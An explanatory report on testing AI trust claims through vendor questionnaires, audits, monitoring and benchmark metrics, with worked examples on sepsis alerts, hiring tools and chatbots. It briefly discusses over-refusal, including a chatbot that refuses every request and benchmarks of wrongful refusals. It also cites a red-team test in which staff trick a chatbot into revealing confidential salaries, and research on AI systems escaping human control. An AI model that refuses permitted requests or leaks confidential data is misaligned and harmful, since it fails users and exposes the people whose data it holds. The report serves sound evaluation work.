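# Can Questionnaires, Audits and Monitoring Show That an AI System Is Trustworthy?

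## What does it mean to show that an AI system is trustworthy?

An AI system is a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Hospitals buy such systems to warn staff about deteriorating patients, employers buy them to sort job applications, and companies use chatbots to answer questions. Buyers seldom build the system themselves and often cannot examine how it works. Regulators and insurers are in much the same position. All three rely on written questions to the seller, audits by independent assessors, and monitoring once the system is in use.

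Questionnaires, audits and monitoring are all ways of testing a trust claim. A trust claim states that a particular system has a specific property, to a specific degree, in a specific use. "Our product is trustworthy" is not a trust claim because it doesn't specify a property or a use. The vendor is the organisation that makes or sells the system, including the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, often after buying it from a vendor.

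### What "trustworthy" covers

A standard list of properties comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. Congress called for guidance on AI risk in a 2020 law, and the agency answered with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary and applies to any sector. The chapter that defines the properties, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), has seven headings:

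- Valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and goes on meeting them without failure for a given time under given conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists attack and unauthorised access, and it recovers from unexpected events.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it, and someone answers for its results.
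- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what that output means for its purpose.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over facets of their identity.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisations responsible have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other properties of trustworthiness. These properties can conflict. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, which can in turn affect fairness. One property also does not guarantee another. A transparent system may be inaccurate, and a system whose predictions balance across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

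The framework is under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Newer US documents may also use "SI", for superintelligence, instead of "AI", because President Trump ordered federal agencies to switch terms in September 2026, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new heading but still lists the framework under its old name.

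### From claim to evidence

People can observe an alert, a rejection letter or a chatbot's reply, but they can't observe any of the seven properties directly. Safety concerns what a system would do in conditions that may not have arisen yet, and security concerns attacks that nobody has tried. Reliability covers a period that is mostly in the future. Whether a system is explainable depends partly on who needs the explanation, and accountability and privacy depend on what people do with the system and its data. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) describes a further difficulty with fairness: it has several reasonable definitions, so it is often unclear what an evaluator should measure. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks for AI, therefore differ from rulers and scales. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), they "indirectly measure abstract constructs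 for which no definite metric exists".

Social scientists have long had this problem with concepts such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted a social science method to AI. Researchers start with a broad idea, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument that fits the definition, and only then take measurements. The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups. The researcher first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then chooses observable signs, such as a sentence that equates a group with an animal or a disease. Human annotators count those signs in a sample of the system's outputs. A colleague might object that the signs leave out common slurs, and that objection would still apply even if the annotators had counted perfectly. Because the definition is separate from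 the instrument, people who know nothing about software, including members of the groups concerned, can argue about the definition. NIST took a similar approach in a pilot evaluation called ARIA 0.1, which combined several indicators in a "measurement tree" to measure a target concept.

A claim that an AI system is trustworthy is linked to a property of the system, the property to a metric, and the metric to evidence. A metric is a number that someone calculates from the system's behaviour to represent the property. Three invented claims illustrate these links.

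| Claim | Property | Metric | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical alert "finds 80% of cases" | Detection of an illness early enough for staff to act | Share of patients with the illness for whom the alert fired in time | Alert logs matched to diagnoses |
| A hiring tool "selects women and men at similar rates" | Equal treatment of women and men who apply | One sex's selection rate divided by the other's | Counts of applicants and selections, by sex |
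| A chatbot "does not help with dangerous requests" | Refusal to give useful help towards serious harm | Share of dangerous test requests that draw useful help | Test requests, replies and graders' verdicts |

Every link involves a decision that the data cannot settle. Suppose the hiring tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, so the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. Someone still has to decide whether 0.8 counts as "similar", and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. Even a ratio of exactly 1 would not show that the tool picks people who can do the job, since a lottery would produce the same ratio on average.

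The chatbot claim is harder to support, because it contains no number and allows no exceptions. It is false if the chatbot gives even one helpful reply to a dangerous request, and a thousand refusals can't rule that out, because the next user may phrase the request in a way that no tester thought of. A vendor could defend a narrower claim about how often the chatbot gives useful help on a described set of requests, but a buyer may well take the original claim as a promise about every request.

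In a draft on AI measurement, NIST said it did not believe that anyone could develop a single meaningful metric for all of AI. Such a metric would spare buyers this work.

### Errors and ground truth

The clinical alert shows how much a true claim can leave out. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 adults, and 500 of them develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert fires for 400 of the 500, so the claim that it finds 80% of cases is true. The 100 it misses are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 20% (100 of 500). The alert also fires for 1,600 of the 9,500 patients without sepsis. These are false positives, so the false positive rate is about 17% (1,600 of 9,500).

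Ward staff get 2,000 alerts, of which 400 are correct, so they answer four false alarms for every true one. A vendor who quotes only the 80% detection rate is telling the truth but leaving out the proportion of false alarms, which may determine whether nurses keep responding. An alert that fired for every patient would detect 100% of cases and be useless. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every request would satisfy the claim about dangerous requests, but it would produce a false positive whenever a pharmacology student asked about overdoses.

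To count errors, an assessor needs ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome to compare with the system's output. NIST, following an international standard, defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". For sepsis, a hospital might accept its billing codes, the treating doctors' notes, or the verdict of specialists who reread each patient's chart. These sources will disagree about some patients, so the error rate calculated for the same alerts will depend on which source the hospital chooses. Ground truth can also be missing for some cases. An employer learns how the people it hired perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed. For the chatbot, ground truth is largely the opinion of graders about what counts as help, and Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no universally agreed labels.

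A flawed ground truth can also make a repeatable measurement invalid. A measurement is repeatable if doing it again under the same conditions gives nearly the same result. It is valid if it measures the property its users want to know about. The technical term is construct validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats as the basic concept that AI evaluation should take from measurement science. Suppose the hospital judged its alert against billing codes and found that it caught 400 of 500 sepsis cases, or 80%. Suppose also that 200 more patients had sepsis that no doctor recognised, so no code recorded it, and that the alert missed them too. The alert then caught only 400 of 700 cases, or 57%, but every analyst who used the same codes would still get 80%.

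With a chatbot, even repeatability needs checking. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, that the outputs of AI systems usually vary, sometimes widely, when the input stays the same. A tester who sends each dangerous request once therefore sees only one of many possible replies. The word "reliable" can also confuse readers. In NIST's list it describes a system that performs as required without failure, while statisticians use it for a measurement that gives consistent results, so a test that is reliable in the statisticians' sense can show that a system is unreliable in NIST's.

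### Version, use and population

The definition of validation that NIST quotes refers to "a specific intended use or application", so a claim that names no use leaves nothing definite to validate. The population matters just as much. If the sepsis alert is moved to wards where 1% of patients develop the condition instead of 5%, and both error rates stay the same, then among 10,000 patients it finds 80 of 100 cases and raises about 1,670 false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct falls from one in five to about one in 22. In practice the error rates may change too, because the patients differ in age and other illnesses.

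Wallach and colleagues conclude from this dependence on context that evaluators must state which population they are measuring and how they sampled it, and must check validity again before using an instrument in a new context. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly warns that a construct validated for one class of AI system may not apply to another.

A claim must also name the version of the system, because vendors keep changing their products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion about the most capable models or the companies that build them can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They propose attaching explicit conditions to every finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when an important condition no longer holds.

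A claim that an AI system is trustworthy has to identify the whole system, not just the model's version number. The model is the trained mathematical core that turns an input into an output. The system also includes the vendor's standing instructions, filters that screen requests and replies, tools such as web search, the score that triggers an alert, the screen that displays it, and the people who act on it. Two hospitals that run the same sepsis model with different alert thresholds can find different shares of cases. A filter may produce most of a chatbot's refusals, so a customer who connects directly to the model gets a product that the vendor's test did not cover. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat an evaluation of one component as an evaluation of the whole system. Rao and colleagues add that benchmarks, the most widely used evaluation tool, do not currently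 measure some of the cases that arise when a model is part of a larger workflow.

With these details filled in, someone could check the first invented claim. It might read: "Version 4.1 of the alert, with its threshold at 0.6, fires at least three hours before diagnosis for 80% of adults who develop sepsis on this hospital's general wards, and fires for no more than 17% of those who do not. Specialists determine who developed sepsis by reviewing the charts."

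### Who checks, and by what method

A vendor that tests its own product has access to the data, the code and the people who wrote it. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) counts this access as an advantage of self-assessment and finds internal evaluations more mature than independent ones. It also warns that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. A customer knows its own patients or applicants and can compare the system's outputs with what later happened to them. But the customer usually knows little about how the product works, and the manager who chose it may not be eager to find fault with it.

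A third party is an assessor who is neither the vendor nor the deployer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) requires only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A separate department of the same company could arguably meet that looser definition, but not the stricter one. In procurement documents, "third party" also refers to suppliers. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, uses it this way in its framework for bank examiners, which groups third parties with vendors under the heading "Third-Party & Vendor Risk".

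The names for the methods also overlap. Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any test or judgement of a system. NIST describes automated benchmarks as a common form of evaluation that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot meet every objective. A questionnaire is a fixed set of questions that a vendor answers about its own system and controls. In an audit, someone independent of a system or organisation examines it against stated criteria. Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system after deployment. Assurance is the wider work of gathering evidence about a system, and about how people built and run it, to justify confidence in it. Certification is a certifying body's formal statement that a system or organisation meets a standard.

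| Method | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A system, test cases and a metric or other yardstick | A measurement or a judgement |
| Questionnaire | Fixed questions and the vendor's knowledge of itself | The vendor's statements, sometimes with documents |
| Audit | Stated criteria, records, interviews and tests | Findings against the criteria, as of a date |
| Monitoring | Logs, user reports and outcomes from live use | A running series of measurements, and warnings when they change |
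| Assurance | Evidence from the other methods and from the development process | A reasoned level of confidence, often with recommended repairs |
| Certification | A standard and an assessor's findings | A certificate for a stated scope, usually for a limited period |

What an audit can reveal depends on its criteria. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes validating a vendor's claims from evaluating a system against criteria independent of the vendor. Validating a claim suits a yes-or-no answer, and US consumer protection law already offers remedies for false commercial claims. But the vendor chooses what to claim. An auditor who confirmed that the sepsis alert finds 80% of cases would have no reason to mention its false alarms, whereas one who asked whether the alert suits the ward would soon have to consider them.

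Kim and colleagues define an audit as a check of a system's outcomes, mostly after release, for failures to comply. Assurance, as they define it, also examines the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and is meant to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. Brundage and colleagues' frontier AI audits, for example, cover a company's governance, information security and internal use of its models, as well as the products it sells. Two reports called audits may therefore cover very different things, so a buyer has to read the scope of each before comparing their conclusions.

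Monitoring can be just as broad. Rao and colleagues divide it into six kinds, covering whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people experience it, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. They consider monitoring a necessary complement to testing before release, which mostly takes place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. It is less clear how monitoring and auditing should fit together, and NIST (2026) lists the relationship between them among its open questions. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep audits of things that change slowly (such as a company's safety culture), extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks on whatever changes fastest.

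## What can a vendor's answers to a questionnaire show?

A buyer can send a questionnaire before it has any access to the system, and the vendor does most of the work. Groups of buyers have pooled their questions so that members don't have to write their own. Five of these shared questionnaires now include sections on AI or are entirely about it.

### The main questionnaires

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, bases its AI questionnaire on its *AI Controls Matrix*, a list of controls (policies, procedures and technical measures that reduce a risk). The June 2026 version of the matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The questionnaire is the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). A typical question is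 whether the organisation reviews its audit policies every year, and a separate section has space for justification and evidence.

Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* costs $7,000 a year and covers 21 risk domains, including AI. Colleges and universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which gained a set of AI questions in 2025. *HECVAT 4* (2025), from EDUCAUSE, the US association for technology in higher education, explains that a vendor fills in the HECVAT once a year and can send the same copy to every institution.

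Banks and insurers can use the workbook described in the *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) from FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats. The GovAI Coalition (2025), a group of more than 850 US public agencies, has the most open-ended form, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. Vendors complete it in free text, and the coalition keeps a public registry of the results.

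| Questionnaire | Main users | Form of the answers | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ | Buyers and vendors of cloud-based AI | An answer for each control, with justification | The vendor itself, or a buyer |
| SIG | Companies with many suppliers | Answers in up to 21 risk domains | The buyer, with grading software |
| HECVAT | Colleges and universities | Answers that a workbook compares with preferred ones | The workbook, subject to the institution's changes |
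| FS-ISAC workbook | Financial institutions | Answers in seven categories, at one of three depths | The institution |
| AI FactSheet | US state and local agencies | Free text | Each agency |

Several of these began as security questionnaires, so a vendor can complete long sections on encryption, staff access and incident response without stating how often its product is wrong. The FactSheet comes closest to covering the trust claims in this report, since it has prompts on performance metrics, current performance, bias and the conditions under which the system does badly.

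### One assessment, from risk tier to decision

Suppose a bank wants to buy a tool that ranks job applicants. Under FS-ISAC's method, the bank's staff first rate the purchase from 1 to 3 in five domains: the use itself, integration with the business, use of confidential data, business resilience, and potential exposure. The highest rating sets the depth of the whole review. If the bank rates exposure 3 and everything else 1, it sends the vendor the Level 3 questions.

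Level 1 is a basic set of questions, mainly for research and educational uses. Level 2 adds questions on topics including model validation and legal compliance, and Level 3 adds topics including data retention, change management and logs. Banks may move questions between levels, so two banks that both report a "Level 3 review" may have asked different questions. The bank can also send a separate questionnaire to its own personnel department, which may know more than the risk staff about how recruiters will use the rankings.

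The vendor then answers and attaches documents. A sample form in *Revamping Third Party Vendor Assessments for the Age of Large Language Models* (Schwenger, 2024) pairs many yes-or-no questions with a request for documents, such as records of security testing or a model card (a short description of a model's purpose, tests and limits). Some vendors offer a third party's certificate instead of an answer. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) tells vendors to cite the relevant page or section of any attachment, so that reviewers don't have to search the whole document.

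The instruments differ most in how they score answers. FS-ISAC's workbook produces no risk rating, and each institution has to apply its own method. HECVAT produces a score. EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* explains that the volunteers who wrote the questions chose a "compliant response" to each. A matching answer raises the score and a different one lowers it, with questions of critical importance counting most. The institution can overrule the compliant response, change a question's importance, or mark a question as non-negotiable.

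Socrative, a classroom quiz app, publishes its HECVAT scores of 89%, 92% and 83% for three types of review. Craciun states in *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)* that the workbook generated these scores from the company's responses. An 89% therefore measures how closely a vendor's description of itself matches the answers the question writers wanted. If ten of a questionnaire's 100 equally weighted questions were about AI testing, a vendor could get all ten wrong and still score 90%. A reviewer who checked the scores by category would see that gap.

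In the last step, the reviewer uses Schwenger's form to rate the risk as low, moderate or high, and then to choose between proceeding, not proceeding, and proceeding with conditions. The form has no formula for turning answers into a risk level, so the reviewer has to judge it. Our imaginary bank might proceed on condition that the vendor supplies selection rates by sex before the launch, with a named person responsible and a deadline. The bank's file then records what the vendor stated on one date about one version of the tool.

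### From a "yes" to a test the buyer can rerun

"Do you test for bias?" is a common kind of question, and the value of the answer depends almost entirely on the details the vendor gives with it. A vendor can truthfully answer yes if one employee once tried a few examples, and a yes alone doesn't show which groups were compared, which metric was used or what the result was. Purdue University gives an example of a weak response, in which a vendor says it has "removed bias" with a training method based on human feedback, so that the model treats all users equally. The vendor names a technique but doesn't report any findings.

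A written policy is somewhat better evidence than an answer alone. The vendor of the hiring tool might attach a rule that staff must compare the selection rates of women and men before every release. The bank still wouldn't know whether anyone followed the rule, but it would know what the vendor had told its staff to do, and could ask for the records of the comparisons that should have been made.

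A test report gives the bank details it can challenge. Suppose the vendor reports that version 3.2 of the tool ranked 4,000 past applications and selected women at 0.91 times the rate of men. The bank can ask where the applications came from, why the vendor tested only for sex, and whether version 3.2 is the one on sale. In Purdue University's example of a strong answer, the respondent audited 100 interactions with a technical support chatbot and found no significant difference in performance between queries in standard and nonstandard English. This answer is also specific enough for a reader to see that the sample is small and that the audit made only one comparison.

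Even strong answers can be incomplete. In another of Purdue University's examples, staff try to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salaries. The chatbot fails two times out of ten, and the team changes its instructions before release. The answer includes no results from a second round of attacks, so a careful reviewer would ask for them.

A buyer has to trust the vendor less if it can rerun the vendor's test. The vendor gives the bank the test applications, the scoring method and access to the same version of the tool, and the bank repeats the test. If the bank's result differs a lot from the reported one, the report was wrong, the tool has changed, or its outputs vary more than the vendor admitted. The bank can then repeat the test on its own past applications to find out whether the result holds for the people who apply to it.

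Few standard questions go this far. The GovAI Coalition's template includes a question about whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's bias, accuracy or disparate impact, and whether the agency can review the study, including its methodology and results. A yes to both parts would let the buyer read the report. HUD, the US housing department, goes further on security. Its requirements include penetration test results and a demonstration of how the system would detect and block unauthorised queries.

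### How much should an answer change the buyer's mind?

Evidence is informative to the extent that good vendors are more likely than poor ones to produce it. As an invented example, suppose a buyer is choosing among 100 good vendors and 100 poor ones, where "good" means that the vendor's tool would pass a sound bias test in the buyer's own setting. When asked "Do you test for bias?", 98 of the good vendors and 85 of the poor ones answer yes, but 80 of the good and 10 of the poor can supply a passing result from a test that can be rerun.

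| What the vendor does | Good vendors | Poor vendors | Share who are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes | 98 | 85 | 54% |
| Answers no | 2 | 15 | 12% |
| Supplies a rerunnable test | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Does not supply one | 20 | 90 | 18% |

Before asking, the buyer had a 50% chance of picking a good vendor. A yes raises that only to about 54% (98 out of 183), while a no lowers it to about 12% (2 out of 17). The question is therefore informative mainly when a vendor answers no, which only 17 of the 200 do. The request for a test is informative whichever way the vendor responds.

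By Bayes' rule, the odds that a vendor is good, given the evidence, equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the rate at which good vendors produce the evidence divided by the rate at which poor ones do. It is 98/85, or about 1.15, for a yes and 80/10, or 8, for the rerunnable test. If only 20% of vendors were good, a yes would raise the chance that a vendor is good from 20% to 22%, and a passing test would raise it to 67%. A third of the vendors that supplied a passing test would still be poor, perhaps because they had tuned their products to it.

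Asking many weak questions may be little better than asking one, because a vendor's answers are rarely independent of one another. If they were independent, ten answers with a likelihood ratio of 1.15 each would raise a probability of 50% to about 80%. But when the same sales team fills in the whole form with the same aim, a vendor that says yes to the first question will probably say yes to the other nine, so the buyer may learn little more from ten yeses than from the first.

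### Do the answers match the facts?

Replacing invented rates with real ones requires comparing answers with what happened later. The insurance industry has done this for cybersecurity. Companies that want cyber insurance fill in a self-assessment with hundreds of questions, and Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched the answers to the broker's records of claims. It gave each control a "signal strength" based on the correlation between the answers and the claims. Marsh McLennan (2023) reported that automated hardening, which applies secure configurations to systems without manual work by staff, had by far the strongest link to fewer incidents.

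Self-reported answers can therefore be informative, perhaps in part because companies do admit to gaps. StrategicRISK's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective* reports that only 24% of the businesses had implemented the patching control, so claiming to have it distinguished a company from most of the others. The effects can be modest, though. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood* reports that, in the broker's 2025 update, organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. If 10% of the companies that don't rehearse had such an event, about 8.7% of those that do would have one.

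These are correlations. A company that rehearses may also have a larger security budget, which may be what protects it. The claims came from US clients of a firm that sells insurance and risk advice. Most importantly, the data concern cybersecurity, where insurers have years of claims and broadly agree on which controls matter. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study for AI, comparing questionnaire answers about bias or accuracy with later failures.

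For AI, the best direct evidence is about what vendors leave out. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or read them. Two researchers scored each vendor's disclosures from 1 to 3. Sixteen vendors got the top score for explaining what their tool was for. But 22 got the bottom score on training data, and 21 reported no performance results, although the form includes a prompt for them. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. Some vendors gave figures that were hard to interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and one answered the question about performance with the time its customers saved on writing reports.

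The interviews suggest why. Vendors expected competitors to obtain anything they wrote, through public records requests or from the registry itself, and several saw the form as a way to attract customers. Others couldn't answer because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about its training. Kuehnert and colleagues measured how much vendors disclosed but did not check whether it was true. The vendors they studied had also chosen to take part in a transparency effort, so vendors in general may disclose less.

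The companies that build those underlying models also tend to disclose little about them. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored major developers on 100 transparency indicators, which cover topics such as training data, the model itself and its effects after release. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) gives 13 companies a mean score of 41 out of 100, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

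The mean fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The index measures public disclosure, and a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that developers increasingly share information privately. But a small vendor that builds a hiring tool on one of these models often has nothing to tell a buyer who asks about training data.

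Regulators have occasionally tested whether a specific claim was supported. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised that its software produced severe "hallucinations", or invented statements, at a rate of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain what any such metric means and how the company calculates it.

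The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought similar cases against IntelliVision and Workado, and both companies settled. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for advertising its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias, and that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, although it had claimed millions. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing.

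All three cases concerned advertising, but a vendor could have made the same claims in a questionnaire, where they would have looked like strong answers. A reviewer who rewarded specificity alone would have preferred "98% accurate" to an honest "about 50% on ordinary text". The cases can't show how common such claims are, since regulators pick the claims that look weakest.

### Why ask at all?

Many of the people who send questionnaires distrust the replies. In *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, Lee (2025) cites a figure that only 34% of supplier-risk professionals believe what they read in security questionnaires, and adds that buyers often treat a returned form as a pass without evaluating it. Lee wrote the article for Vanta, a company with a commercial interest in replacing questionnaires, but the complaint is consistent with Kuehnert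 and colleagues' findings.

The best reason to keep asking is that a vendor's written answers can become part of the contract, whereas a salesperson's spoken assurance is hard to prove a year later. The GovAI Coalition released its FactSheet together with standard contract clauses for AI systems, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers both critical to reforming how governments buy AI. According to Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025), the 2026 edition of the SIG lets users lock a completed questionnaire against later changes, which helps preserve a record of who claimed what.

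Liability makes false answers expensive, which also makes vague answers more attractive. It is hard to sue over a promise of "thoughtful design", and vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that legal risk was one of their reasons for holding back. Liability therefore helps a buyer only if the buyer asks for a claim that could prove false, such as an error rate for a named version on described data, and declines to sign until the vendor supplies it. Speakers at a conference session reported by ISACA (2025), a professional association for IT auditors, also advised buyers to ask whether the contract gives them audit and monitoring rights, so that they can check the answer later.

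Requests for documents also show when those documents don't exist. Some vendors in the FactSheet study left the field on responsible AI blank, supplied a broken link, or wrote that their governance process was still in progress. In the invented example above, the buyer only had to send an email, and the vendor's failure to supply a test cut the chance that the vendor was good from 50% to 18%.

Lee estimates that a questionnaire takes a vendor five to 15 hours, and that larger companies may receive hundreds a month. Filling in HECVAT once a year and reusing the copy saves much of that labour, but a vendor that has since updated its model may be sending out answers about a product it no longer sells. Reading the answers also takes time and expertise, and EDUCAUSE's *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026) describes reviewers who have begun to explore whether AI can help. AI could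 find blank fields and missing attachments, but it could not tell from the form alone whether a reported error rate was true.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the FactSheet to open a conversation, not as the basis for a technical evaluation or a quality certificate. One vendor in their study wrote that it managed bias through a "mandatory human review process". This answer is very weak evidence that the system is fair, but the buyer can follow it up by asking who the reviewers are, how many outputs they see, how often they overrule the system, and whether the buyer can have the log.

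## Do the usual metrics measure reliability, fairness and safety?

When a vendor answers a questionnaire with a number, the buyer can check it, but the number may measure the wrong property and so lack construct validity. Validity also depends on what people conclude from the score, so the same score can support one claim and not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

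### What counts as evidence of validity

A valid metric has to cover the whole property it is meant to measure, which psychologists call content validity. Wallach and colleagues give the example of counting text that demeans social groups. People from those groups might object that the definition leaves out a familiar pattern, calling people with disabilities "inspirational". A test of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests has the same weakness if it covers weapons and hacking but leaves out fraud.

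A metric should also agree with other measures of the same property and differ from measures of other properties. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, compared its test of wrongful refusals with XSTest, an older test that uses harmless prompts with alarming wording. The rank correlation was −0.16, so a model that did well on one test was, if anything, slightly more likely to do badly on the other. At least one of the tests must be measuring something other than a general tendency to refuse harmless requests. The opposite problem would arise if a count of demeaning text rose and fell with a count of merely hostile text, because the first count might then be detecting hostility.

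The most persuasive evidence for a metric is that it predicts real outcomes. If the sepsis alert's score on old records predicts how many cases it catches on the wards next month, the hospital can rely on the score even if nobody fully understands why the alert works. Some properties have no accepted outcome to predict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applied Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to research on whether AI systems could escape human control. It had to leave out comparison with a validated standard because none exists.

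Finally, using a metric can have harmful consequences. Wallach and colleagues point out that a company that uses its measurements to suppress demeaning text could end up censoring members of the demeaned groups who want help writing about their lives. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. An invalid benchmark could lead to heavy obligations for the wrong developers and falsely reassure everyone else. Researchers disagree about whether consequences are part of validity, but a buyer has to consider them either way.

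Many benchmarks come with little of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Keyword searches, a language model and human reviewers were used to select them from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark defined the property it was meant to measure, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

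Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested properties such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity. Some compared their benchmark with others for similar properties (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference between two models was due to chance.

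Bean and colleagues also show how a convenient source of questions can distort a score. Exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's result on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. One limit of the review is that a single expert coded most of the papers, and when two experts coded the same 46, their agreement was only moderate. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, and those may be better or worse.

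### Reliability: accuracy, calibration and consistency

Accuracy is the share of answers or tasks that a system gets right. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, a well-calibrated system is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Consistency is how often repeated runs of the same task give the same result. Vendors usually quote accuracy, which is weak evidence of calibration or consistency.

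*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for all of these as they apply to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as databases. To measure consistency, a tester runs each task several times and finds the share of successes, p. The task's consistency is (2p − 1)², and the system's consistency is the average over all tasks. It equals 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds exactly half the time. To measure calibration error, the tester groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

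Three invented systems show how far these metrics can diverge.

| System | Accuracy | Consistency | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: solves the same eight of ten tasks on every run; always reports 99% confidence | 80% | 1.00 | 19 points |
| B: solves each of the ten tasks on 80% of runs; always reports 80% confidence | 80% | 0.36 | 0 |
| C: fails all ten tasks on every run; always reports 0% confidence | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

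A and B have the same accuracy but would cause different problems at work. Once the staff know which two tasks A fails, they can do those by hand and leave the other eight to A, as long as they ignore its stated confidence. B can fail on any task, and if a company runs the same task on it five times, the chance that all five runs succeed is only 33% (0.8⁵). C is useless but gets perfect scores on two of the three metrics.

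Although B is well calibrated, it reports 80% every time, so its confidence can't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. The ability to separate successes from failures is called discrimination, a statistical term unrelated to unfair treatment. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and B scores 0.16 while A scores about 0.20.

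Rabanser and colleagues applied 12 such metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks. They also tested whether agents coped with tool failures and reworded requests, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose noticeably while overall reliability improved only slightly. Stronger models released since then may be more reliable, but a buyer can't infer that from their accuracy.

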